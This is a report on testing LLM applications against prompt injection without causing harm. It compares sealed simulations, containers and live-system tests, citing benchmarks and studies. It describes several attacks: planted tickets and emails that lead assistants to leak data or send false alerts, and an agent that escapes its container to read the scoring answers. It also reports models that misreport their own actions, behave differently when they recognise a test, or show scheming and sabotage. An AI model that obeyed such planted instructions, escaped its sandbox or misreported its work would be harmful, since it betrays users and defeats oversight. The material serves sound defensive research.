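# Attack-testing LLM applications without causing harm: disposable tenants, marker values, callback collectors and limits on damage

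## What an active attack test does and what it can damage

An active attack test, or active test for short, sends real attacks to a running application and lets them take effect. This report covers tests of LLM applications, which are products built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who reviews an application's code or settings may suspect a weakness, and an active test shows whether an attacker could use it to extract private data or misuse the functions the application controls. If the test involves real records, money or customers, a successful attack can do the same damage as a criminal's would.

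### How an LLM application works

A language model takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software does everything else. Before each run of the model, that software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, passages from a search through company documents, and notes from earlier conversations (the application's memory) into one long text, the prompt. The prompt also lists tools, which are functions the model can call to act outside the conversation, for example to send an email. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and lets the model continue.

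Baek, Noh and colleagues ran customer-service and office applications in a loop of this kind for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The loop ended when the task was complete or the step limit was reached. Many applications also have filters. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes one filter that screens user input and another that screens the model's output, sometimes including its tool calls before they run.

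For example, a software company might rent out a customer-support assistant to online shops. The assistant searches a shop's documents, reads shoppers' support tickets, sends email, issues refunds and deletes records. Each shop has its own tenant, a separate space in the shared service with its own users, data and permissions. The software runs every tool call under an account that belongs to the shop, and the model has no permissions of its own. If that account can refund any order, anyone who can steer the model can obtain a refund on any order. The separation between shops depends on the code that checks which tenant each search and tool call belongs to.

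### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An attacker steers the model by getting instructions into the prompt. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types them in, as when a shopper tells the assistant to disregard the refund policy. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content the application will read later, such as a ticket, a document or a web page, and the person using the application then is usually someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built for the purpose.

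This weakness exists because language models don't separate commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts them with databases. A programmer can make a database keep the two apart, so that nothing in the data runs as a command. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's application scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. In the worst case, he says, this is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The support assistant's tools cover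 email, refunds and deletion.

It is less clear how often attackers do this in practice. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, issued a new edition of its ranking of risks to LLM applications in August. Prompt injection came first. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it was followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which covers applications with more power to act than they should have. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that the number of recorded incidents is fairly low. Prompt injection's top ranking therefore reflects what an attack could do at least as much as the number of known attacks.

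### Why a test of the bare model is not enough

A simpler test is to ask a model bad questions and read what it writes. This produces only text, though offensive or dangerous text can matter a good deal. A model on its own has no refund tool, so if a tester asks it to pay someone, it can only write about paying. Capitella and Cross (2026), two security consultants, argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough, because the damage comes from how inputs and outputs move through the rest of the application.

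The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A model that is easily tricked does little harm in the support assistant if the refund tool will only refund the card used for the order. Conversely, if the document search returns another shop's files, even a model that resists every attack offers no protection. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a practitioners' guide, counts the second case as a failure even when the model does not use the files, because the data has already crossed the boundary. It recommends sending attacks through the application's own interface, so that they pass through its filters, and keeping the model version, prompts, tools and permissions the same as in production (the system that real users have). Tests of single components are still useful because, as IMDA notes, a correct answer can hide an earlier fault, such as a search that fetched the wrong documents.

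### One harmless test, step by step

Suppose testers want to know whether a shopper could use a ticket to get internal notes out of a shop by email. They create an invented shop with an invented order and attach an internal note to the order. The note contains a marker value, which is a meaningless code that occurs nowhere else. They open one mailbox for the invented shopper and another for the invented attacker. Before the test starts, they write down that the attack succeeds if the code arrives in the attacker's mailbox.

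The testers begin with an ordinary ticket about a late parcel. They check that the assistant answers the shopper and that the log of tool calls shows the email. If they skipped this check and a later attack test logged no tool calls, they couldn't tell whether the assistant was safe or the log was broken.

Then one of the testers submits another ticket through the web form that shoppers use. It also complains about a late parcel, but it includes a passage asking the model to send the internal note to the attacker's address. The testers confirm that the software fetches this ticket into the prompt. OWASP AI Exchange recommends the same check for planted documents, because an attack that never reaches the model doesn't show how the model would have responded. A colleague logged in as an employee of the shop then asks the assistant to deal with the open tickets, a routine request that an employee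 would make without suspecting anything.

If the attack works, the model calls the email tool with the attacker's address and puts the code in the message. The testers check the tool log and the mailbox for that message, because the assistant's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Baek and colleagues found mismatches between what their agents claimed and what they had done. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests for this in a support-desk task where the wrong reply tells a customer that a refund request is with the finance department, although nobody has sent it there. The assistant could just as well make the opposite error and send an email without mentioning it in its summary of the tickets. The testers save the logs, repeat the attempt, and at the end delete the tickets, the note and the mailboxes.

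Capitella's *Spikee* describes a smaller test of this kind on a demonstration webmail program with a button that summarises the inbox. The inbox held a message with a password-reset code, and the test used 60 variants of a hostile email to try to get that code into an outgoing link in the summary. Nineteen succeeded. The test script searched the summaries for the link but never opened it, so it could record a success without sending the code anywhere.

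### What a successful attempt can damage

Everything in the walk-through belonged to the testers. In a real shop's tenant, the same kind of attempt can cause several kinds of harm, and a single attempt can cause more than one.

Deletion is the most obvious damage. If the assistant erases a shopper's order history, the shop has to restore it from a backup, if it has a recent one. The attack can also make the refund tool pay out on an order that nobody returned, and the shop must then ask a stranger for its money back.

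Messages to real people are harder to undo. A shopper who reads that the shop has cancelled her order may buy elsewhere before a correction reaches her. Even a careful test set-up can let messages reach real people. Baek and colleagues ran most of their tools on local stand-ins without internet access, but Slack, the workplace chat service, was difficult to imitate, so they connected to a real workspace, where real users could see anything the agent posted.

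A test that exposes private data makes the tester an unauthorised reader. If the assistant emails a real shopper's home address to the test mailbox, the shop has a privacy breach, even if the test was well intentioned. The harm can also spread beyond the organisation that agreed to the test. A burst of odd refunds may lead the shop's payment company to block its account, which delays other people's purchases. A test can also harm outsiders directly. In 2026, models in security evaluations by Anthropic got into real systems after a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

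A test can put load on the application and cost money even if every attack fails. An attempt, meaning one complete run of one attack, may involve many model and tool calls, each of which costs money. A few thousand attempts overnight could use up the shop's monthly allowance and leave shoppers waiting in the morning. Capitella advises testers to agree on a request rate with the client, and to send one request at a time if they are unsure.

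Residue, which tests leave in memory, search indexes and logs, is the easiest kind of damage to overlook. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected instruction could copy itself into an application's memory and so survive into later sessions. Deleting a document also does not guarantee that it disappears from the search index or from temporary copies, which is why OWASP AI Exchange makes this a separate test. In the support assistant, the shop might delete the planted ticket while a copy stays in the index. If the assistant fetches that copy weeks later while answering a real shopper, the attack could run again with nobody watching. Logs may also hold a private address long after the test ends.

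### What penetration testing supplies, and what it does not

Security testers met most of these hazards long before language models. In penetration testing, people with permission to attack a system try to break in as a criminal would. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that such tests can put systems out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Its safeguards also suit tests of LLM applications. Rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) described as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test", set out in writing what testers may and may not touch. Testers who need administrator rights get new accounts, which the organisation disables or deletes afterwards. Testers can also plan to stop at the last step before an action that would cause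 damage.

Cloud providers adapted these habits to services that many customers share. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* encouraged outside researchers to create a few test accounts or trial tenants and use only their data to demonstrate leaks between tenants. Microsoft keeps that advice in its current rules, which also cover AI services, and tells anyone who accidentally finds other people's data to stop immediately, report it and delete it. Web testers contributed out-of-band detection, which catches effects that don't appear in an application's reply. They run their own server, called a callback collector, and watch whether the application contacts it.

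Language models undermine two of the assumptions behind this tradition. In NIST's account, a successful attack verifies the flaw, and if an attack proves impossible, the tester tries another. An LLM application may ignore the same ticket many times and then act on it, because models usually choose their words partly by chance. Results vary even in ordinary tasks. Baek and colleagues ran six scenarios ten times each on one model, with no attacker present, and 31 of the 60 runs met every safety criterion. Since 31 is not a multiple of ten, at least one scenario must have had mixed results, though some of the variation may come from the second model that played the user. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

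The other assumption is that a person decides on each step. A conventional attack program carries out the steps its author wrote. With a language model, as Greshake and colleagues observed, the attacker may only need to state a goal, and the model can work out the details. For example, a planted ticket might ask the support assistant for a refund without naming an order. The assistant could search the shop's records, choose another shopper's order, refund it, email that shopper a confirmation and close the ticket, even though the test plan mentioned only the refund. A plan to stop just before the damaging step relies on a person deciding each step, but here the application may take several more steps before anyone reads the log.

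So where testers run the test matters more than it used to. NIST had already advised organisations to consider testing a similarly configured copy of the system with false personal data, but warned that copies usually differ from the original, so testers can miss flaws. Some practitioners would run every attack in a sealed simulation, with imitation tools and no outside connection, so that a successful attack can't damage anything real. Others would test the live system under strict limits, because they think only it has the permissions, integrations and configuration that attackers will meet. A middle position is to use a production-like system with the real code and access checks, where testers fill a disposable tenant with invented data and accounts of their own, then destroy the tenant when they finish.

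## The case for sealed environments with simulated tools

Some attacks can only run to the end in a sealed environment. Suppose a planted ticket tells a shop's support assistant to delete every order. On the live system, testers would have to stop the assistant before the deletion and guess what it would have done next. If the deletion tool is an imitation and nothing connects to a real shop, they can let the assistant finish, count the missing orders and start again. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which a planted email sets off a hidden command that wipes a user's files. Such damage may be permanent on a live system, but testers can reverse every action in DTap's imitation services.

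Simulated tools also make it easy to repeat attacks, which testers want to do many times because results vary from run to run. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. Sending that many hostile tickets to a shop's live assistant would make it hard for the shop to serve its customers.

Every simulated run can start from the same state. If the first attempt refunds an order, a second attempt on the same shop may fail only because the order has already been refunded. A simulation can restore the order before each attempt, which allows fair comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues ran their tasks with and without an attack, and tested several defences against a shared set of attacks. On a subset of attacks that they chose because agents were especially vulnerable to them, adding written warnings about planted instructions cut the attacks' average success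 rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

### Three ways to imitate a tool

When the assistant calls the refund tool, a sealed environment has to return an answer. An emulated tool uses another language model, which reads the tool's description and writes a plausible reply. A scripted tool is a short program that finds the order in memory, marks it as refunded and returns a confirmation. The testers can also run a working order system, with its own database, in a container, an isolated package of software on their own machine.

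| Form | State it keeps | How testers judge success | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated tools | Starting data and a history of calls, which the model has to keep consistent | Usually another model reads the record of the run | Plausible replies can hide wrong data, and an attack can fool the simulator or the judge |
| Scripted tools | Data structures in memory | Code compares the data before and after | Tools do only what their author programmed, and checks can miss partial harm |
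| Containerised software | Files, databases and accounts | Code inspects the final state, often alongside a model that reads the record | Agents may get stuck before they meet the attack, and running real code puts more strain on the seal |

### Emulated tools

Emulation is quick to set up because nobody has to write the tools. An early example was ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports that ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases. An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers accepted only 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks.

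Newer emulations are larger. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with 914 simulated tools from 30 services. They used ToolSimulator, software from Amazon's cloud business, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tools' replies based on each service's history and the scenario's starting data. Wang, who developed the software, recommends it in *ToolSimulator* over live calls, which can expose personal data, and over simulations with fixed replies, which fail in longer exchanges.

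Each scenario in Jung and colleagues' test combined a harmless user request with some condition, such as a planted instruction, that could lead to harm. Two models then read the record of each run, and the researchers counted harm only if both models found it. Under this rule, between 7.6% and 31.6% of scenarios ended in harm, depending on the agent. Counting harm when either model found it would have added 15 to 30 percentage points, so the judging rule matters as much as the choice of agent.

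The simulation can also be inaccurate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the data before a tool call, the call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the new data. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. The test was strict, since one wrong field counted as a failure, even a timestamp that no model could have known. The models also ran without their reasoning mode.

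Still, many of the errors would be hard for a tester to notice. When four of the models failed on calls that changed three or more items, 50% to 64% of those failures had exactly the right reply but the wrong data. A refund in the support assistant might change the order, the shop's balance, the stock count, the shopper's history and a log. An emulated tool could confirm the refund and then, two calls later, show the order as unpaid. An attack that relies on the refund might then fail for a reason that doesn't exist in the real shop.

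Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues had already objected in *AgentDojo* (2024) that, in prompt injection tests, the simulator and the judge may read the same hostile text as the agent, so a strong enough attack could take over either of them.

### Scripted tools

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore wrote their tools as ordinary code. They built four invented settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Emails, bookings and balances are objects in a running program, and 74 tools can read or change them. Placeholders in emails, files and web pages mark where the attack text goes. The researchers combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

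After each run, a short program compares the data from before and after to check, for example, whether money went to the attacker. The program doesn't use a model to decide whether the attack succeeded, so the attack can't manipulate the decision. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than a quarter of cases.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. It also describes a useful control in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If an agent can't make a bank transfer when its own user asks for one, its failure to make one for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

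Scripted tools are also the easiest to seal. An imitation email tool with no code for sending email, for example, can't send one by mistake. The tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) change data in memory and return invented observations. They never contact a real service, run a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) or use real credentials.

The checks can miss harm, though, because they detect only what their author specified. One attack in AgentDojo's travel setting aimed to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was 0% because the check required both. A run that leaked the user's information without booking the hotel would therefore be recorded as a failed attack.

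### Real software in containers

Containers let an agent use working programs without reaching anyone else's. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents a real browser, shell and file system, and ran local copies of OwnCloud, GitLab and Plane, which companies use to share files, manage code and track work. In some of the 356 tasks, simulated colleagues tried to manipulate the agent. After each run, a script inspected the files, databases and websites. GPT-4.1 also read the record of the run, because the script would miss a failed attempt to leak a document.

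GPT-4.1 judged that the seven models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which they reached the risky point. In 35% to 49% of all tasks, they never reached it, typically because they couldn't navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. If testers counted those runs as safe, less capable models would look safer. Today's agents probably get stuck less often, so older results like these are a poor guide to how they behave.

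Chen and colleagues built working replicas of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce. The replicas copy the names, inputs and reply formats of the official tools, or of widely used community versions, and testers can reset them to any saved state. Of the 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks, and code checks the outcome of each one, for instance whether the imitation PayPal has processed a payment. Attacks planted by a third party succeeded in 17.7% to 55.7% of cases, depending on the agent and its model. The researchers selected attacks that had already worked on another agent, so these rates don't estimate how an average attacker would fare. The realism took a lot of work, with 17 specialists spending about 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months.

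Nguyen and colleagues used a plainer design. Their agent issues one shell command at a time in a container with a read-only system and restricted outgoing network traffic. It works on 40 tasks, such as debugging a program, and the researchers plant 56 kinds of attack in file names, settings, terminal output and similar places. To judge whether an attack succeeded, a script checks the container before the researchers discard it, and GPT-4o-mini reads the record of the run. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to GPT-4o-mini and in 15.4% according to the script.

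The script can also find more than the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the script found 11.4% and the model 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the lower figure as evidence of resistance, because a spending cap had ended runs early.

### The OpenClaw lab

Testers can also run a real agent on a real computer and simulate only the tools that reach other people. In *OpenClaw at Work*, Kahadze describes such a lab at Promptfoo, which makes software for testing LLM applications. OpenClaw is an assistant that can browse the web, read and write local files, and send messages. The testers set up a local copy as a personal coding assistant and put decoy documents and marker values in its workspace.

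Recording stubs replaced the SMS, email and social media services. They logged each action the agent requested and returned a plausible answer without carrying it out. The stubs were loopback sinks, meaning that traffic looped back to the computer that sent it. The agent could "send" a message to a list of contacts, but the message only went to a log file.

The testers controlled the web pages as well. Chhabria explains in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents* that Promptfoo generates a page to suit the agent's job, such as a travel blog for a travel assistant. It hides the attacker's instructions in invisible text, code comments or ordinary-looking paragraphs.

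In the first of three phases, the pages led the agent to list its capabilities, including file access and shell commands, and the testers used this list to target the later attacks. In the second, the agent read local documents and wrote new files based on them, including a handover note that contained exact passwords, a token and contact details. Kahadze treats such a file as a danger in itself because other people or programs may later trust it.

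In the last phase, the testers checked whether the agent would also contact the outside world. In the run that Kahadze documents, the agent visited a page and then announced a security incident that had never happened. The announcement, which told people to stop releasing software, went to two SMS contacts, an email list and the social media sink.

A model's account of its own actions is unreliable, so the testers took their evidence from the sink logs and the files on disk. The logs recorded the recipients and wording of the messages the agent tried to send. Chhabria does the same in tests of data theft, taking the evidence from a callback collector so that nobody has to interpret the model's words. For other kinds of misbehaviour, Promptfoo uses a language model to grade the response.

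The lab documents a single attack chain, and Kahadze gives no success rate and doesn't compare OpenClaw versions, models or approval settings. The set-up was also permissive by design, since the same agent could browse, open files and send messages. In the published configuration, the user's request told the agent to visit the page and complete a "loopback status drill". The user had therefore asked for some sort of drill, and the wording hinted that no real person would receive the result. An agent might be more careful after an ordinary request to summarise a page.

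### What a simulation leaves out

The main objection to sealed tests is that a simulation contains only what its builders put in it. The support assistant may be dangerous because somebody gave its account permission to refund any order, or because an old connection to a marketing system is still switched on. A scripted refund tool will include these faults only if the testers already know about them.

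Some evidence suggests that an attack's success depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded with their shell-only agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once can fail when repeated with the same agent. The replay also left out attacks that had failed with the shell-only agent but might have worked in the commercial ones.

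That result suggests that simple test set-ups exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency across benchmarks, with more unsafe behaviour reported in more realistic environments. Their comparison is weak because the 40 benchmarks also differ in tasks and scoring. They class only five as containerised or live, and one of those, AgentDojo, actually keeps its data in program objects. Since a simulated success rate could be too high or too low, testers can't simply adjust it to get the real one. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test.

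One answer is to make the copies more exact. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares 14 coded imitations of tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 records of real calls, half of which had failed. The researchers reconstructed the data behind each real call so that the imitation started from the same point. On two measures of text similarity, the imitations scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator, which tended to return generic error messages. This is good evidence about the tools' replies, but a faithful copy of Lark doesn't include the permissions that each company sets for itself.

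Testers can answer many useful questions without the company's real settings. They can compare two models, try out a defence or search for promising attacks in a simulation, then repeat a few of the tests somewhere more realistic. But this approach can miss attacks that fail only because the simulation lacks a connection they need.

### Keeping the seal

A simulation is also safe only while it stays sealed off from real systems. Testers may be tempted to connect real services when tools are hard to imitate, as when Baek and colleagues connected their agents to a real Slack workspace. The seal can also be missing without anyone noticing, as in Anthropic's evaluations. In the OpenClaw lab, the sinks covered three channels, but the agent also had a browser and listed shell access among its capabilities. Kahadze mentions no block on other traffic.

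Containers need particular care because the agent runs real commands inside them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an agent that was told to find a vulnerability but instead started a container with extra privileges and read the answers from the host machine's files, without ever analysing the target. The paper argues that a test environment must be more secure than the system under test, because otherwise breaking out may be easier than doing the task. It recommends hardware-enforced isolation and separate privileges for the agent and the answers.

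*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) offers a more practical checklist. The agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should not run as administrator by default. Testers should also keep it away from the control channel of Docker, the software that manages the containers, because it could use that channel to start containers of its own. The checklist also covers the scoring code, and reviewers should ask what would happen if the agent controlled each input. Before the first attack, testers can check the network seal by trying to reach a server of their own from inside the environment. If the request arrives, they don't start the attack.

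## The case for testing the live system

Suppose an engineer temporarily widened the permissions of the support assistant's refund account and forgot to narrow them again. A simulation built from the design documents would still have the old permissions, so an attack that failed there could succeed in the real shop. Supporters of live testing argue that many serious faults arise this way, long after the design was written, and that testers can find them only by attacking the application that customers use.

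### How the live system differs from a copy

The live assistant differs from a test copy in more than its permissions. Somebody may have loosened its filters last week because shoppers complained, and it may still be connected to outside services that everyone has forgotten about. It also has caches, which are temporary copies of documents and search results that speed up its answers. If the shop withdraws a confidential price list, the list may remain in the live cache, but a newly built copy of the system starts with an empty cache.

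OWASP AI Exchange traces many failures in document search to faults of this kind rather than to the model. For example, a shop may restrict a file to its managers, but the restriction may not carry over to the search index. Testers who only send prompts can miss that. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. Fabian directs Google's red teams, which attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The article gives no figures, and its claim supports testing the whole application more than it supports testing the live one.

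*ClawsBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that copies contain errors. It compared its imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services with replies from real accounts, found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug, and recorded 65 quirks of the real services.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four silent faults in a simulated database. When an agent misspelled a field name in a search, for instance, the database ignored the mistake and returned every record, so the agent treated the results as filtered. Another fault always returned the most compliant records, so agents could never reach the ones they were supposed to leave alone. The researchers wanted to measure whether agents would stray, but the simulation had made straying impossible. They found this by looking for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent, not from a failing test, and they threw out 51 runs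 in all.

Testing a copy can also exaggerate the danger. The tests for *INFUSE* sent stolen data to dummy addresses, and the paper notes that whether such a theft would work in production depends on each company's controls on outgoing traffic.

### Real settings with invented data

OWASP AI Exchange's advice to match production concerns the application's settings, such as the model version and permissions, so testers can follow it without touching customer records. For example, they can set up a fictional shop with the same refund permissions, filters and model as production, then fill it with made-up orders.

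Google's AI red team follows a strict version of this rule. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, its testers never have access to real customer data during exercises. If they find a flaw that might give them access, they take steps to avoid touching the data. They create synthetic accounts to attack and target only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages.

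Invented data makes a test less realistic. A planted ticket that ranks first in a search of 20 invented tickets might rank far lower among 200,000 real ones and never reach the prompt. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises testers to plant attacks in low-ranking documents as well as in one that is sure to rank first.

### Financial firms already test live systems

Europe's financial regulators accept the risks of live testing for some of the sector's most important systems. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming) is a framework for controlled attacks on banks, payment systems and other financial firms. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that ordinary penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, so they don't show how a determined attacker would work through a firm's people, processes and technology together. In a TIBER-EU test,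 an outside company first researches who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions.

Authorities can adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires certain firms to run such tests. They must do so at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, including the criteria for deciding which firms must take part. Its first recital says that the regulation mirrors TIBER-EU's method (Springlex copy, 2025). According to DORA TLPT, an unofficial guide, the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks and firms cannot use a replica in place of the live system.

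A small control team inside the bank manages the test and its risks. The team keeps it secret from almost everyone else there, including the security staff, because the test also measures whether they notice and respond. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the work and can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules.

Preparation can take up to six months. The control team lists the critical functions to include, ten at most as a rule of thumb, and the systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers to reach. The bank's management approves this scope and the authority validates it. The bank also checks that it can restore the systems from backups. Its contracts with the testers forbid acts such as making uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupting critical functions or attacking systems outside the scope. If a supplier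 runs part of the bank's technology, the ECB recommends a contract that allows testing of that part too.

Once the attack begins, the control team can pause or end it at any time if anyone fears damage. Some of the team's members are at the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, so they can stop the bank from calling the police about its own test. The ECB warns that even with these precautions, a test could crash critical systems or lose, alter or expose data.

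Regulators rely on such tests, which suggests that a large organisation can attack its own live systems in a controlled way. But the safeguards only partly suit LLM applications, because the support assistant could refund several orders before anyone on the control team answered the phone. Testers would also have to repeat each attack many times, putting the live system at risk each time.

### Whether test results hold in the real system

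Nobody would need to take the risks of testing a live system if a simulation gave the same results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports one of the largest comparisons of the two. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. After its release, they measured its behaviour in real conversations. Across 60 pairs, each combining one type of misbehaviour with one release, the forecasts matched the real rates fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect) on a logarithmic scale.

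Some forecasts were still badly wrong. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations, so that only the technical environment differed from production. They concluded that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if they had copied that environment perfectly. They suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed. This strongly supports live testing, because few teams would think to copy such a detail. But the study measured how models behave with ordinary users, and prompt injection may not depend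 on the environment in the same way.

Results can also fail to carry over because a model recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Many of the tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may also not suspect one unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed unprompted suspicion in 26.8% of runs that tested for scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own goals) and in 0.018% of real conversations.

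Simulated tools are often easy to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which one model invents a scenario and writes the tools' replies for another. They showed the tested model a record of the test beside a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test about half the time. When the simulating model drafted each step several times and revised it with criticism from the tested model, the tested models chose the test more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 26% of pairs, compared with 10% before, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 23%, compared with 14%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still much harder to fool, at 7% (previously 2%) and 6% (previously 1%).

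Part of the problem may lie in the task rather than the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the two and notes that some high-stakes tasks may look like tests wherever a model meets them. To keep the task the same in both records, Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message. Even with the better of their two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulation less than 20% of the time. Live testing would remove the clues in the environment but not those in the task, since a ticket that asks the assistant to send internal notes to a stranger looks just as odd in the real shop.

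It is harder to show that recognition changes what models do. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic tests, scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic scenarios no longer provoked. But the revised scenarios had also drifted from their original instructions, so realism wasn't the only thing that changed. The same paper cites Gram, a study of Google's Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the researchers made environments more realistic and also gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of realism either.

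The evidence from models' written reasoning is just as mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, so this doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

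Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can also skew its answer. For *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked four models this question ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4 always concluded that it was being tested, but the records showed that models treated the question itself as a clue. A model's silence about being tested also proves little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that what a model learned about tests in training may make it behave more safely in them, even if its reasoning never mentions them.

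The setting can also affect a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared models with and without tools, using the same prompts and rules in 1,500 invented financial scenarios, and found that access to tools was a major cause of unsafe behaviour. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step web tasks, but that planted instructions succeeded up to 100% of the time when the same models worked as coding agents. The attacks differed between the two settings, so the comparison is not clean, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model that resists attacks in a browser will also resist them in a support desk.

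Better simulations can close much of the gap. Williams and colleagues simulated tools for coding agents inside OpenAI, using about 120,000 records of real sessions. They gave the model that wrote the tools' replies the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. They then used a second model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated. With these aids, it picked the simulated session in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6% and close to chance. But the method needs detailed production records, which a small company may not have or may not be allowed to use.

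None of these studies ran the same attacks on the same application with simulated tools and then with real ones. They show that results from a copy can be misleading, sometimes by a large factor, but they don't show how much the attack success rate on a good copy would differ from the rate on the live system. The evidence is a reasonable case for some live testing, but only a weak case for running every attack on the live system.

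### The objections

Live tests affect people who never agreed to them. An employee may spend the morning on a ticket planted in the real queue. The assistant also relies on a model provider, a mail service and a payment company, and the shop can't consent to an attack on their behalf. Google avoids this problem by attacking only what Alphabet owns and manages, but a small software company that rents almost everything would have little left to test under that rule.

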